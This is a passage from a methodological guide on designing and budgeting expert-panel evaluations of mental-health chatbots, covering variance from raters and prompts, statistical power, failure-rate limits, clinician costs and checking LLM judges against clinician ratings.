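Suppose that k raters each score two chatbots' replies to the same n prompts. For each rater and prompt, subtract chatbot B's score from chatbot A's. The difference has four parts:

difference = average difference + prompt effect + rater effect + residual

The prompt effect arises because chatbot A may do better on grief than on panic attacks. If each chatbot answered each prompt only once, this effect also includes chance variation in the replies. The rater effect is a clinician's preference for one chatbot, perhaps because A writes shorter replies and the clinician likes short replies. A rater's general severity cancels out because it affects both chatbots' scores equally. The residual is everything else, including rating mistakes.

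The study's result is the average of all n × k differences. It contains n separate prompt effects, k separate rater effects and nk separate residuals, and averaging divides each variance by the number of separate values. So

variance of the mean difference = prompt variance / n + rater variance / k + residual variance / (nk)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Judd and colleagues give equivalent formulas for 15 designs, but they define the variances on a different scale, so their values need converting before use in this formula.

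In an invented case, let the prompt variance be 0.5, the rater variance 0.1 and the residual variance 1.0, on a five-point scale. A rater variance of 0.1 means that clinicians' personal gaps between the chatbots have a standard deviation of about 0.32 points. If A were better by 0.3 points on average, about one clinician in six would still prefer B. The researchers can afford 500 ratings of each chatbot:

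| How they divide the ratings | Prompt term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, all on the same 100 prompts | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| 5 raters, each on 100 different prompts | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 25 raters with 20 prompts each, 5 raters per prompt | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 100 raters with 5 prompts each, 5 raters per prompt | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

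With five raters, the rater term makes up about three-quarters of the variance in the first row. Adding prompts doesn't reduce that term, so even with unlimited prompts the standard error would be the square root of 0.1/5, or 0.14. The last row is the design that Li and colleagues used for CounselBench. Using 25 raters gives most of the same advantage.

Adding experts also cannot make up for having too few client profiles. Kiuchi and colleagues had 15 experts but only six profiles. With these invented variances, the standard error for six profiles would stay above 0.29 however many experts joined the panel.

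A common analysis averages the panel's scores for each reply and then tests the difference across prompts. This leaves out the rater term and gives a standard error of 0.08 whether the panel has five raters or 100. Treating all 500 differences as independent gives 0.06. If the five raters are meant to represent clinicians in general, the correct standard error is nearly three times that.

The benefit of adding raters depends on the rater variance. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, five raters would have a standard error of 0.09 and 100 raters 0.08, so recruiting the other 95 would barely improve precision. Researchers can get some idea of the rater variance by working out the difference between the chatbots separately for each rater.

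### Two panels that show the rater term

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) did this to their own study in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight LLMs each summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored every result from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The task is very different from counselling and the raters were not clinicians, but many counselling studies also have a small panel score every response.

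In the usual analysis, the LLMs differed with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, and 19 of the 28 pairs differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger pool of raters, the p-value was 0.76 and no pair differed significantly. Dropping one rater changed which LLM ranked first in two of the three cases. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first without one rater and last without another.

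One rater gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09, and the third was indifferent. LLMs that used more emojis therefore did well with one rater and not with another. Clinicians may well differ in the same way over long replies or replies that include a disclaimer.

Based on the published analysis, this panel's rater variance for a difference between two LLMs is about 0.14 and its residual variance is about 1.3, so the invented case's values of 0.1 and 1.0 are plausible. With three raters, the standard error would still be about 0.21 points even if they rated unlimited sentences, and the best and worst of the eight LLMs were only 0.34 points apart.

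Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that ranking the LLMs reliably would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences, and that three raters could not do it with any number of sentences. The figure of 27 is probably too low, because the raters' disagreements about the LLMs were larger than the differences between the LLMs' averages. In that case, the standard estimate of the real differences is zero, and if that estimate is right, no panel could rank the LLMs. But a p-value of 0.76 from three raters is poor evidence that the LLMs were equally good, because a panel that small would miss all but large differences.

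A small panel can detect a large difference. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports scores from four raters, with two rating each simulated hearing consultation. All four scored the AI higher, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. Removing any one rater still left a gap of 1.10 to 1.60 points.

The p-values for those gaps are below 10⁻¹⁴. This must mostly reflect the number of consultations, since four raters are too few to give that much certainty about raters in general. If the four are treated as a sample of possible raters, a rough calculation from the published gaps gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05. The result probably holds for other raters too, but the evidence for that is modest.

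### Power

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. A panel of five has low power because its standard error is large and because the study has to estimate the variation between raters from only five people. The usual correction for the second problem, which Judd and colleagues use in their power calculations, raises the threshold for significance in the invented case from about two standard errors to nearly two and a half.

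| | 5 raters, 100 prompts | 5 raters, unlimited prompts | 100 raters, 5 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to detect a true difference of 0.3 points | 34% | 37% | 91% |

According to Judd and colleagues, many researchers are surprised when power levels off below 100%, because they are used to studies in which more data eventually settles the question. If raters and prompts vary about equally, Judd and colleagues advise enlarging whichever sample is smaller. In psychology experiments, that is usually the materials. One meta-analysis they cite found an average of 80 participants per study but only 12 items to judge. In chatbot studies, the raters tend to be the smaller sample.

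With five raters and 100 prompts, a study reaches 80% power only if the difference is at least about 0.55 points. With 100 raters, a difference of 0.25 points is enough. In Tan and colleagues' study, five psychologists scored seven LLMs, whose averages were within 0.14 points of each other. If the variances were similar to the invented ones, the study had very little chance of telling the models apart.

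Few studies make this calculation in advance. Kiuchi and colleagues say they based the size of their study on the sessions and ratings they already had. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that researchers justify their sample size and report the smallest effect they could have detected. Readers could then tell whether "no significant difference" means that two chatbots are similar or that the panel was too small to detect a difference.

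### Raters per item and raters in total

Several recent papers on AI evaluation examine how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulations based on datasets in which many people had labelled the same material, such as offensive comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They created one artificial model that labelled items just as people do and a slightly worse one, then checked how many items and raters were needed to tell the two apart. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the combination that needed the fewest ratings nearly always had more than ten raters per item.

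Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the customary three to five raters per item are often too few. Researchers need more raters per item to measure how well a model reproduces the whole spread of opinion, but extra items help more than extra raters if they only want to know how often it matches the majority. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the dataset and the measure.

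These numbers don't carry over directly to a panel of clinicians. *Forest vs Tree* compares models by how well they predict people's labels, not by how highly people score the models' replies. It also simulates new, independent raters for every item, so five raters per item could mean 500 people for 100 items, whereas counselling studies usually have the same five people rate every item.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the effect of having the same raters see many items. They used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. One simulation used the same panel for every conversation, and another drew new raters each time. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a comparison of accuracy was 0.045 with the fixed panel and 0.019 with new raters. An analysis that ignores who gave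 which rating can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

In a second dataset, raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. Accounting for these batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. The effect could be even larger in a counselling study, where raters may personally prefer one model. The rater term in the variance formula represents such preferences, but the simulated raters had none because the researchers made the worse model by changing responses at random.

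### How certain is a reliability coefficient?

The ICC or alpha that a study reports is also an estimate from a sample. If five raters score 20 replies and the consistency ICC is 0.50, Shrout and Fleiss's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.71, which runs from "poor" to "good" on Cicchetti's scale. With 90 replies, the interval narrows to between 0.40 and 0.60.

Rating more replies helps less with ICC(2,1), which counts differences in rater severity as error, because five raters are a very small sample for estimating how much clinicians differ in severity. If severity is normally distributed, the 95% interval for its variance runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. For example, if the reply variance is 0.5, the noise variance is 0.3 and the estimated rater variance is 0.2, the estimated ICC(2,1) is 0.50. Even with unlimited replies and the other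 two variances known exactly, the 95% interval for ICC(2,1) would run from 0.20 to 0.57.

Published intervals often leave out how much a result depends on which raters were chosen. The interval for VERA-MH's alpha narrowed from 0.71–0.89 after 30 conversations to 0.71–0.82 after all 90. Bentley and colleagues used a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing conversations at random from the study, with repeats allowed, and recalculating alpha each time. The spread of the results shows how much alpha depends on which conversations were in the study. But every redrawn dataset contains ratings from the same six clinicians, so the interval doesn't measure how much alpha depends on which clinicians did the rating. It also treats the 90 conversations as independent, although each user profile appears in nine of them.

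The emoji study shows how far off such an interval can be. Alpha for the three raters was 0.014, and resampling the items gave an interval from −0.011 to 0.039. Leaving out one of the raters lowered alpha to −0.109, well outside that interval.

Resampling raters as well as items is reasonable for a panel of 123, but it works badly for a panel of five. About 96% of the resampled panels would include the same person more than once, and a person always agrees with their own duplicate. A small study would be more informative if it published the coefficient for each pair of raters and each rater's average for each system.

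### When no failures turn up

A chatbot that gives no dangerous replies in 90 test conversations may still give one later. If p is the true proportion of conversations with a dangerous reply, the chance of seeing none in 90 is (1 − p)⁹⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 3.3% and lower when p is higher, so 3.3% is the upper 95% confidence limit for p. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit by dividing three by the number of conversations.

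| Clean conversations | Failure rate could be as high as | If raters catch 80% of failures | If raters catch 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| 90 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 360 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.2% |

The last two columns allow for failures that raters miss. If the true failure rate is p and raters catch a share s of failures, they report failures at a rate of p × s. When they report none, the second column gives the upper limit on p × s, so dividing that figure by s gives the upper limit on p. Nobody knows s for clinicians, because there is no better standard to compare them with. The LLM judges that Bentley and colleagues tested caught 77% to 85% of failures, counting the clinicians' consensus as correct.

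*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that the bootstrap also performs poorly. With no failures in 90 conversations, both methods give an absurd interval of 0% to 0%. The bootstrap does so because every sample it draws from those conversations also has no failures. The limits in the table come from an exact calculation, which doesn't have this problem.

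The effective sample size may be smaller than the total number of conversations. Jafari and colleagues' 360 replies came from four LLMs, so finding no failures would have put an upper limit of 3.3% on each LLM's failure rate, not the 0.8% that applies to all 360 replies together. The VERA-MH conversations came from three chatbots, 30 from each. If a chatbot always fails with certain kinds of user and never with others, repeating the same ten profiles adds no information. Even if it failed with none of the ten, it could still fail with up to 26% of the kinds of user they represent.

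Having several raters per conversation helps to catch more failures, but how many more depends on how researchers combine the votes. If three raters each catch 80% of failures independently, at least one of them will notice 99% of failures, but a majority will notice only 90%. In practice the gain is smaller, because clinicians are likely to miss the same subtle failures.

When failures are rare, it is better to rate more conversations than to have more raters judge each one. If five raters judge the same 90 conversations and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.3%, even assuming they would catch every failure. If the same 450 ratings cover 450 different conversations and no failures are found, the limit is 0.8%, even assuming each rater catches only 80% of failures. Other raters can then check any flagged conversations for false alarms.

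### What five raters can settle

Five raters are weakest at showing whether clinicians in general would accept a single reply. If only 55% of clinicians found the reply acceptable, all five raters would still accept it 5% of the time, so a unanimous panel can't rule out that nearly half the profession would object. Showing that at least 90% of clinicians accept the reply would take 29 raters, all in favour. Five are enough if the question is only whether a company's own clinical team approves.

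Five raters can often tell which of two systems is better if they score enough different prompts and the gap is large, roughly half a point or more in the invented case. Agreement among all five is encouraging but not decisive, because even if clinicians at large were evenly divided, all five would prefer the same system one time in 16.

Five raters can measure the rate of a common failure reasonably well. If they agree that 20 of 100 representative conversations are unsafe, the 95% interval is about 13% to 29%. That interval assumes their threshold for "unsafe" is right, and five other clinicians might set a different one. The panel would have to read several thousand conversations to measure the rate of a failure that happens once in 1,000.

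## What expert time costs and how to spend it

Reading 3,000 conversations at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to $75,000, not including the cost of writing a rubric and training raters. Few researchers have that much money, so most must choose which ratings to leave out.

### What a budget pays for

Researchers have to find qualified people and check their credentials, write the rubric, train the raters, pay for the rating itself and settle disputed scores. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, a study of whether chatbots do users' thinking for them, includes a cost table:

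| Work | Hours | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating the experts and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 | 24% |
| Training the reviewers | 15 | $1,500 | 14% |
| Main annotation | 163 | $6,528 | 62% |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 | 100% |

Preparation took 38% of the money, which paid for a coding scheme with 20 attributes, a manual with worked examples, a set of reference answers and a trained panel. After a workshop on their disagreements, the six reviewers the researchers kept matched the reference answers more often, by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The gain is modest, and practice alone may explain part of it. The seventh reviewer's score fell by 0.9 points, which is well within chance variation for about 400 judgements, but this reviewer also had the lowest agreement overall.

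Preparation probably took longer than the 15 hours in the table, which may leave out some of the training. Fifteen hours shared among seven reviewers is about two hours each. At the pace of the main phase, coding the 50 practice replies would have left each reviewer about half an hour to study the manual and attend the workshop. The table also has no line for recruitment or for building the web tool that reviewers used. Settling disputes took little time in the main phase because most replies had only one rating.

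In the main annotation, graduate trainees paid about $40 an hour produced 4,924 ratings. Each rating took about two minutes and cost about $1.33. That is very quick for reading up to 300 words, recording 15 codes and highlighting the passages that justified them.

CounselBench's raters took about twice as long. Li and colleagues report a median of 82 minutes for 20 answers, or about four minutes each, including writing reasons for the scores. The middle half of raters took between 52 minutes and 3 hours 9 minutes, so a budget based on the median could easily fall short. Speed may also affect the results. The slower half of raters flagged more sentences as medical advice, either because they read more carefully or because objections take time to write.

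The more rating experts do after training, the smaller the share of the budget that goes on training. Baldo and colleagues recruited five psychologists through professional contacts, screened their credentials and interviewed them. Each psychologist then practised on two transcripts, with feedback, before labelling 55 more. Practice was therefore a small part of the labelling, though this doesn't count the work of developing the ten categories.

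Spending too little on training can waste the money spent on rating. In the early trial of VERA-MH, clinicians with little training agreed only 36% of the time on whether the chatbot had responded to risk with appropriate action. Belli and colleagues could use these ratings to improve the rubric, but not as a dependable reference standard.

### What clinicians earn

Expert pay varies widely. Kiuchi and colleagues paid their outside experts 500 yen, a little over $3, for each set of three counselling sessions. Even if every expert had received this fee, the 54 sets would have cost 27,000 yen, less than $200. Some of the experts were co-authors and the others came from professional networks, so the study relied more on goodwill than on pay.

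Zhong and colleagues give two conflicting figures for what they paid evaluators. In one appendix, they report that the people who evaluated their chatbot earned 35 yuan an hour, about $5, which they describe as double the local rate for research assistants. In another, they report that the experts who helped with annotation and evaluation earned $45 an hour, compared with $25 to $30 for local assistants. One of the figures may be in the wrong currency. The difference is too large for anyone to use the paper to budget a similar study.

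In the United States, advertisements for AI evaluation work give a better idea of current prices:

- Mercor's *Psychiatrist*, a listing from a company that recruits specialists for AI laboratories, offers $150 to $350 an hour.
- Mercor's *Child & Adolescent Mental Health Clinical Advisor (AI Safety Benchmark Project)* offers $80 to $150 an hour for writing scenarios, refining rubrics and reviewing conversations between teenagers and AI companions.
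- Mercor's *Psychologist* (2026) offers $70 to $78 an hour for writing and checking psychology problems.
- Mercor's *Licensed Psychologist* offers $38 an hour for comparing AI replies on how well they interpret people's thoughts and feelings.
- Terac, another recruiter, offers $60 to $160 an hour, with the highest rates for work that requires a clinical licence or a specialism.

These are advertised rates for somewhat different jobs, and a client would presumably pay the recruiter's fee as well. They still show how much the choice of profession affects the cost. At four minutes a reply, three psychiatrists would need about 72 hours in total to rate the 360 replies in Jafari and colleagues' study. At Mercor's rates for psychiatrists, that would cost between $10,800 and $25,200. Graduate trainees at $40 an hour would cost $2,880, but they might not notice the same problems.

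Some panels charge no fees. The clinicians who rated conversations for Bentley and colleagues did so as part of their salaried jobs, which took hours they could have spent on other work for their employer. In its *Call for Participants*, Sentio University asks more than 100 therapists and graduate students to volunteer for one 90-minute video session, in which they play suicidal users and judge an AI system's replies. At $80 to $150 an hour, 100 such sessions would cost $12,000 to $22,500. Volunteers make a large panel affordable, but the researchers promised not to ask them for more work, so there is little time to train them and no chance to have them rate anything again.

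### What length caps leave out

The simplest way to save clinicians' time is to give them less to read. Bentley and colleagues limited each conversation to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Reading 4,000 words takes about 17 minutes at a typical speed, and the clinician then fills in a 34-item form. The limit also kept the workload similar across conversations. It may have improved agreement too, because in practice rounds clinicians were less consistent when rating chatbots that gave long replies covering many points.

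A word limit also restricts some chatbots more than others. One that writes 600 words at a time reaches 4,000 words after about six replies, while a terse one can continue to the turn limit. The wordy chatbot then has fewer chances to ask about suicide, but also fewer to say something harmful. Bentley and colleagues made every conversation end with a chatbot reply, so that a user's last-minute disclosure would get a response. They acknowledge that the cap makes the conversations less realistic, and they plan to test longer ones.

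Baldo and colleagues had their psychologists label only the first 60 therapist turns of each transcript, so that the budget would cover more transcripts. This is sensible for common techniques such as asking questions, but riskier for those used towards the end of a session, such as agreeing on what the client will do before the next one. In long sessions, the cap could make these later techniques look rarer than they are.

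Reviewers in the cognitive atrophy study rated only ten turns per conversation. Over those turns, all five LLMs shifted from open questions towards closed ones, but we can't tell from the ratings whether the shift continues after the tenth turn. The researchers also cut every reply at 300 words. Chatbots often put a question or a crisis line at the end of a reply, so the cut may partly explain why the reviewers found fewer than one question for every two replies.

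Researchers can check for these problems without paying clinicians to read every long conversation in full. The clinicians could read one in ten to the end, or rate a few late turns with a summary of what came before. If the late turns look no worse than the early ones, the cap probably did little damage.

### How many ratings each prompt needs

Once researchers know what a rating costs, they can work out whether to spend more on new prompts or on extra ratings of the same prompts. Suppose they are comparing two chatbots. Preparing a prompt and both replies costs *a*, and having one rater score both replies costs *b*. If *m* raters score each prompt, a budget *B* pays for *B* / (*a* + *mb*) prompts.

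Let *P* be the prompt variance and *R* the residual variance from the formula for the difference between two chatbots. Leaving out the rater term for now, the variance of the result is (*P* + *R*/*m*) divided by the number of prompts, or

variance = (*P* + *R*/*m*) × (*a* + *mb*) / *B* = (*Pa* + *Rb* + *Pbm* + *Ra*/*m*) / *B*

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on *m*. *Pbm* grows with every extra rating, because the money could have bought new prompts. *Ra*/*m* shrinks, because extra ratings average out mistakes on prompts that the researchers have already paid for. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens when

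*m* = √(*Ra* / *Pb*)

Generating AI replies costs almost nothing. In the cognitive atrophy study, about 46,755 calls to commercial LLMs cost $500, or roughly one cent each. If the prompts come free from a public forum, *a* is therefore about $0.02 for a pair of replies. A clinician on $90 an hour who spends four minutes on each reply costs $12 per pair, which is *b*. With the invented variances used earlier (0.5 for prompts and 1.0 for the residual), the best number of ratings per prompt, *m*, is 0.06. Since a prompt can't have fewer than one rating, each should have one.

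The best number of ratings per prompt rises when prompts are expensive. If a clinician spends 20 minutes writing each scenario, *a* rises to $30 and the best *m* is 2.2, so about two ratings per prompt would be right, which is still fewer than five.

When prompts are nearly free, rating each one several times can waste a lot of money. With 500 ratings, scoring 100 prompts five times each gives a standard error of 0.084, again leaving out the rater term. Scoring 500 prompts once each lowers it to 0.055. Matching that with five ratings per prompt would take 2.3 times the budget.

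The rule applies only to averages. Judging whether a particular reply is safe takes several opinions on that reply. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.27, reaching 0.80 takes 11 raters, or $66 per reply at $6 per rating. Measuring agreement also requires at least two ratings of the same item. Li and colleagues could have estimated the average difference between chatbots more precisely by using 500 questions with one rater each, but they could not have calculated alphas from those ratings.

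### Two designs for the same money

The rule also leaves out the cost of taking on each new rater. Suppose recruitment, credential checks and training cost $270 per person, or three hours at $90. Suppose too that the rater variance is 0.1, as before. About $10,200 would then pay for either of these designs:

| | 5 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same 147 for everyone | 20 different ones each, 400 in total |
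| Preparation | $1,350 | $5,400 |
| Rating, at $12 per pair of replies | $8,820 | $4,800 |
| Total | $10,170 | $10,200 |
| Rating time per person | 19.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The larger panel spends more than half its budget on preparation and produces a little over half as many ratings as the small panel. But its result is much more precise, because most of the small panel's error comes from having only five people.

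When each prompt has one rating, the best number of ratings per person is

√((*P* + *R*) × preparation cost per rater / (rater variance × *b*))

With these figures, the best number is about 18, so 20 is close to ideal. If clinicians barely differed in which chatbot they preferred (a rater variance of 0.01), the best number would be 58, and five raters with separate prompts would do about as well as 20.

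Forty hours of training, the usual amount for coders of motivational interviewing, would cost $3,600 per person at $90 an hour. The same budget would pay for only two raters and 250 ratings. To match the 20 briefly trained raters, the training would have to cut the rater variance by about 95%, unless it also reduced rating mistakes. Long training is easier to justify when the same people will rate for several studies, or when researchers need dependable labels for individual replies.

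### Overlap and second looks

A serious weakness of the 20-rater design is that no two people rate the same reply, so researchers can't tell a harsh rater from one who happened to get poor replies. They can fix this by having raters share some of the work. For example, each person could rate 15 replies alone and five that four colleagues also rate. The panel would then cover replies to 320 different prompts, 20 of which would get five ratings each. The cost stays the same, the standard error rises only from 0.094 to 0.10, and the researchers can estimate how well raters agree.

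The cognitive atrophy study did something similar on a larger scale. Its main phase collected 4,924 ratings of 4,100 replies, 824 more than one per reply. At $1.33 each, the extra ratings cost about $1,100. A second rating for every reply would have cost about $5,400.

Researchers need to plan which experts will rate the same conversations. Bentley and colleagues halved the work by having three of their six clinicians rate each conversation. But each trio included only one psychologist, so the study's two psychologists never rated the same conversation. Their standards can be compared only indirectly, through clinicians who rated alongside both, even though the study used the psychologists' ratings as its "expert" reference. Kiuchi and colleagues assigned sessions by expert availability rather than at random. The comparison between the three versions of the counsellor still holds, because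 each expert who rated a client's sessions rated all three versions, but comparisons between clients are less secure.

Another way to save expert time is to ask for a third rating only when the first two raters disagree. If they agree, a third rating can't change the majority, so the result is always the same as with three ratings throughout. In the VERA-MH study, a pair of clinicians disagreed on 17% of judgements. Collecting third ratings only for those judgements would have cut the total number of ratings by 28%, from 1,350 to about 976.

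The saving in time would have been smaller, because a clinician has to read the whole conversation to settle one disputed judgement. Each conversation had five judgements. If disagreements were independent, about 60% of conversations would have had at least one and needed a third rater, reducing the number of readings only from 270 to about 235. The method works better for short replies. The third rater also shouldn't know that a judgement is in dispute, because knowing could encourage a compromise.

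Having a second rater check only the replies that the first rater flagged as unsafe costs even less, but it distorts the failure rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and each rater catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The first rater flags 125 replies. If the second rater independently checks those and confirms 66, the study reports a failure rate of 6.6% when the true rate is 10%. The second check removes false alarms but never finds the unsafe replies that the first rater missed. Researchers can roughly estimate how many were missed by having the second rater also check a random sample of the unflagged replies. They can save more by having an LLM judge do some of the rating, if they first check its ratings against those of clinicians.

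### Ratings of superseded models

Expert ratings can be out of date by the time anyone reads them. Kiuchi and colleagues generated their counselling sessions on 12 April 2024, and their paper is dated 27 August 2026. The experts' scores therefore describe GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as they were more than two years earlier. The LLMs that judged the same sessions were newer, from 2026.

Releasing results before journal publication shortens the wait. Bentley and colleagues posted their VERA-MH results in February 2026, and the journal version followed on 29 June. By then, both the chatbots and the test had changed. Clinicians had found the simulated users repetitive, so the developers gave them a better memory of the conversation. The published agreement figures apply to the older version of the test.

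The age of the models matters most for claims about how good or safe a chatbot is. A finding that clinicians disagree about disclaimers may last much longer, although agreement among raters can also change if newer replies are harder to tell apart. The prompts, rubric and rater training can be reused. In the 20-rater design, preparation accounted for $5,400 of the $10,200 cost. Rating 400 replies from a new model would cost another $2,400 at $6 each, plus a short refresher for the raters.

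Comparing the new scores with the old ones is risky, because the raters' standards may have shifted. To check, researchers can mix some of the old replies in with the new ones without telling the raters. If the panel now gives the old replies lower scores than before, its standards have probably become stricter, and a new model that only matches the old model's original average may be better than the old model. Re-rating 40 old replies would add $240.

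## Using a small panel to check an automated judge

An LLM judge can score a reply for about a cent, while a clinician's rating costs several dollars. Many studies therefore use both. Clinicians and an LLM score the same sample of replies with the same rubric, and the researchers compare the results. If the scores match well enough, the LLM scores everything else, including replies from models that come out later.

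The expert check can be very small. In an October 2025 version of CounselBench, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 decide whether each of 3,240 answers contained the fault that its question was meant to provoke. The practitioners' labels described earlier come from another version of the study. One professional checked 96 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of them. GPT-4.1 found the fault in about 43% of all the answers. If the 96 were typical and the professional found the fault about as often, kappa was only about 0.45. Because only one person checked the answers, we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 or the professional was wrong when they disagreed.

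A single agreement figure also can't show what kind of mistakes an automated judge makes. A judge may give a reply the same score every time but be too generous, and a generous judge may still rank the better chatbot first. Researchers need to check separately whether the judge's scores are repeatable, whether they are too high or too low, and whether they rank chatbots correctly.

### Repeatability, level and ranking

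Kiuchi and colleagues did this with four LLMs from 2026, which scored the 18 Japanese counselling sessions three times each on the experts' five scales. These are the results for overall quality, with the scores for the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo on the right:

| | ICC(2,1) between runs | Average difference from panel | Minimal instructions | Structured procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | | | 2.39 | 3.22 |
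| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | +1.53 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | +1.93 | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | +1.17 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 0.81 | +1.37 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

All four judges scored sessions more than a point too high on a five-point scale. The experts clearly preferred the structured version, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored the other one 0.47 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the two almost equally. Only Gemini ranked them in the same order as the experts, although its scores were the least repeatable and the highest. Its ICC is low partly because it scored nearly every session close to 5, which restricted the range of its scores.

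The judges did much better on narrower scales. All four rated the structured version higher on empathy, partnership and drawing out the client's reasons for change, as the experts did. On partnership, Claude Opus 4.8's average was within 0.02 points of the panel's, but Gemini exaggerated the gap between the versions, scoring them 2.92 points apart when the experts scored them 1.11 apart.

The judges' written reasons suggest why overall quality was harder to rate than empathy. The judges often rewarded a respectful tone, an orderly conversation and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained that the counselling was too directive and reflected feelings only shallowly. A scale for overall quality leaves each rater to decide how much these things matter, whereas a scale for empathy leaves less to decide. Averaging the four judges' ratings would not have solved the problem, since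 they all erred in the same direction.

Even a judge that ranks systems correctly can misstate the differences between them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PsychAgent*, had two graduate students with psychology-related training and Gemini 3 rate 522 counselling dialogues from three AI systems. All three raters ranked the systems in the same order. But the gap between second and third place was 0.20 points for one student, 0.38 for the other and 0.47 for Gemini.

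### Judges of suicide risk

The judges in the VERA-MH study used the same form as the clinicians, with its specific questions about behaviour, and agreed much more closely with the experts. Bentley and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge rated the 90 conversations five times. Alpha was 0.92 to 0.98 between a judge's own runs and 0.77 to 0.82 between a judge and the clinicians' consensus.

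The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" on 106 of the 450 judgements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha, 0.82, but caught the fewest of these, 82 (77%, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 84%). GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught the most, 90 (85%, with an interval of roughly 77% to 90%). The intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. Still, a company screening for harm should choose its judge by the share of harmful cases caught, because alpha gives equal weight to disagreements about harmless flaws.

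Similar totals can also hide an automated judge's errors on particular dimensions. GPT-4o used the most severe category for 22% of its judgements, and the clinicians used it for 24% of theirs. On the dimension for AI boundaries, the clinicians marked a chatbot down for diagnosing the user in 10% of their ratings, while GPT-4o did so in only one of 90 conversations. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians on whether chatbots guided users to human care, and the two errors partly offset each other in the total.

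GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus also depended on which chatbot it was judging, with an alpha of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, and the other judges showed a similar pattern, so those conversations may have been easier to rate, although GPT-4o may also be biased towards its own model. The estimates are rough, with only 30 conversations per chatbot, but researchers still have reason to recheck a judge when they add a new chatbot, particularly one that writes in a different style.

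### Judges of forum answers

The judges in CounselBench did worse. Li and colleagues had them rate the same 400 answers as the experts, using the same questions. Most scored the answers higher than the experts did, and many gave LLM answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. Every judge gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even to answers that experts had flagged as harmful or inappropriate.

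The judges also had to copy out problematic sentences, which Li and colleagues compared with the sentences that at least two experts had flagged. Most judges found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences, and some found a few of those containing medical advice. This is worrying for anyone who wants to screen replies with an LLM, but the test was small. For example, at least two experts flagged only eight sentences in GPT-4's answers as medical advice.

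Li and colleagues also conclude that the judges' rankings, except GPT-5's, diverged sharply from the experts'. Their main example is that judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4 on overall quality. But the experts had almost no preference between the two, giving them average scores of 3.26 and 3.28.

All these judges date from October 2025 or earlier, and most were already old then, so the results don't show how well current models would find the same sentences. The Japanese study shows that newer models still rate too generously, at least in broad judgements of quality.

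### Judges do best where experts agree

A judge's reliability depends partly on what it has to judge. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested this with 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They drew 50 conversations from each of four datasets, each with its own framework for rating empathy. The four frameworks had 21 scales in total.

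Three experts in communication, all co-authors of the study, rated every conversation with little training. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the same conversations after seeing three examples with expert scores for each dataset. Using weighted kappa, the researchers compared each pair of experts, then compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' scores. Some of the results were:

| Scale | Typical pair of experts | Gemini and the experts' median |
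|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |

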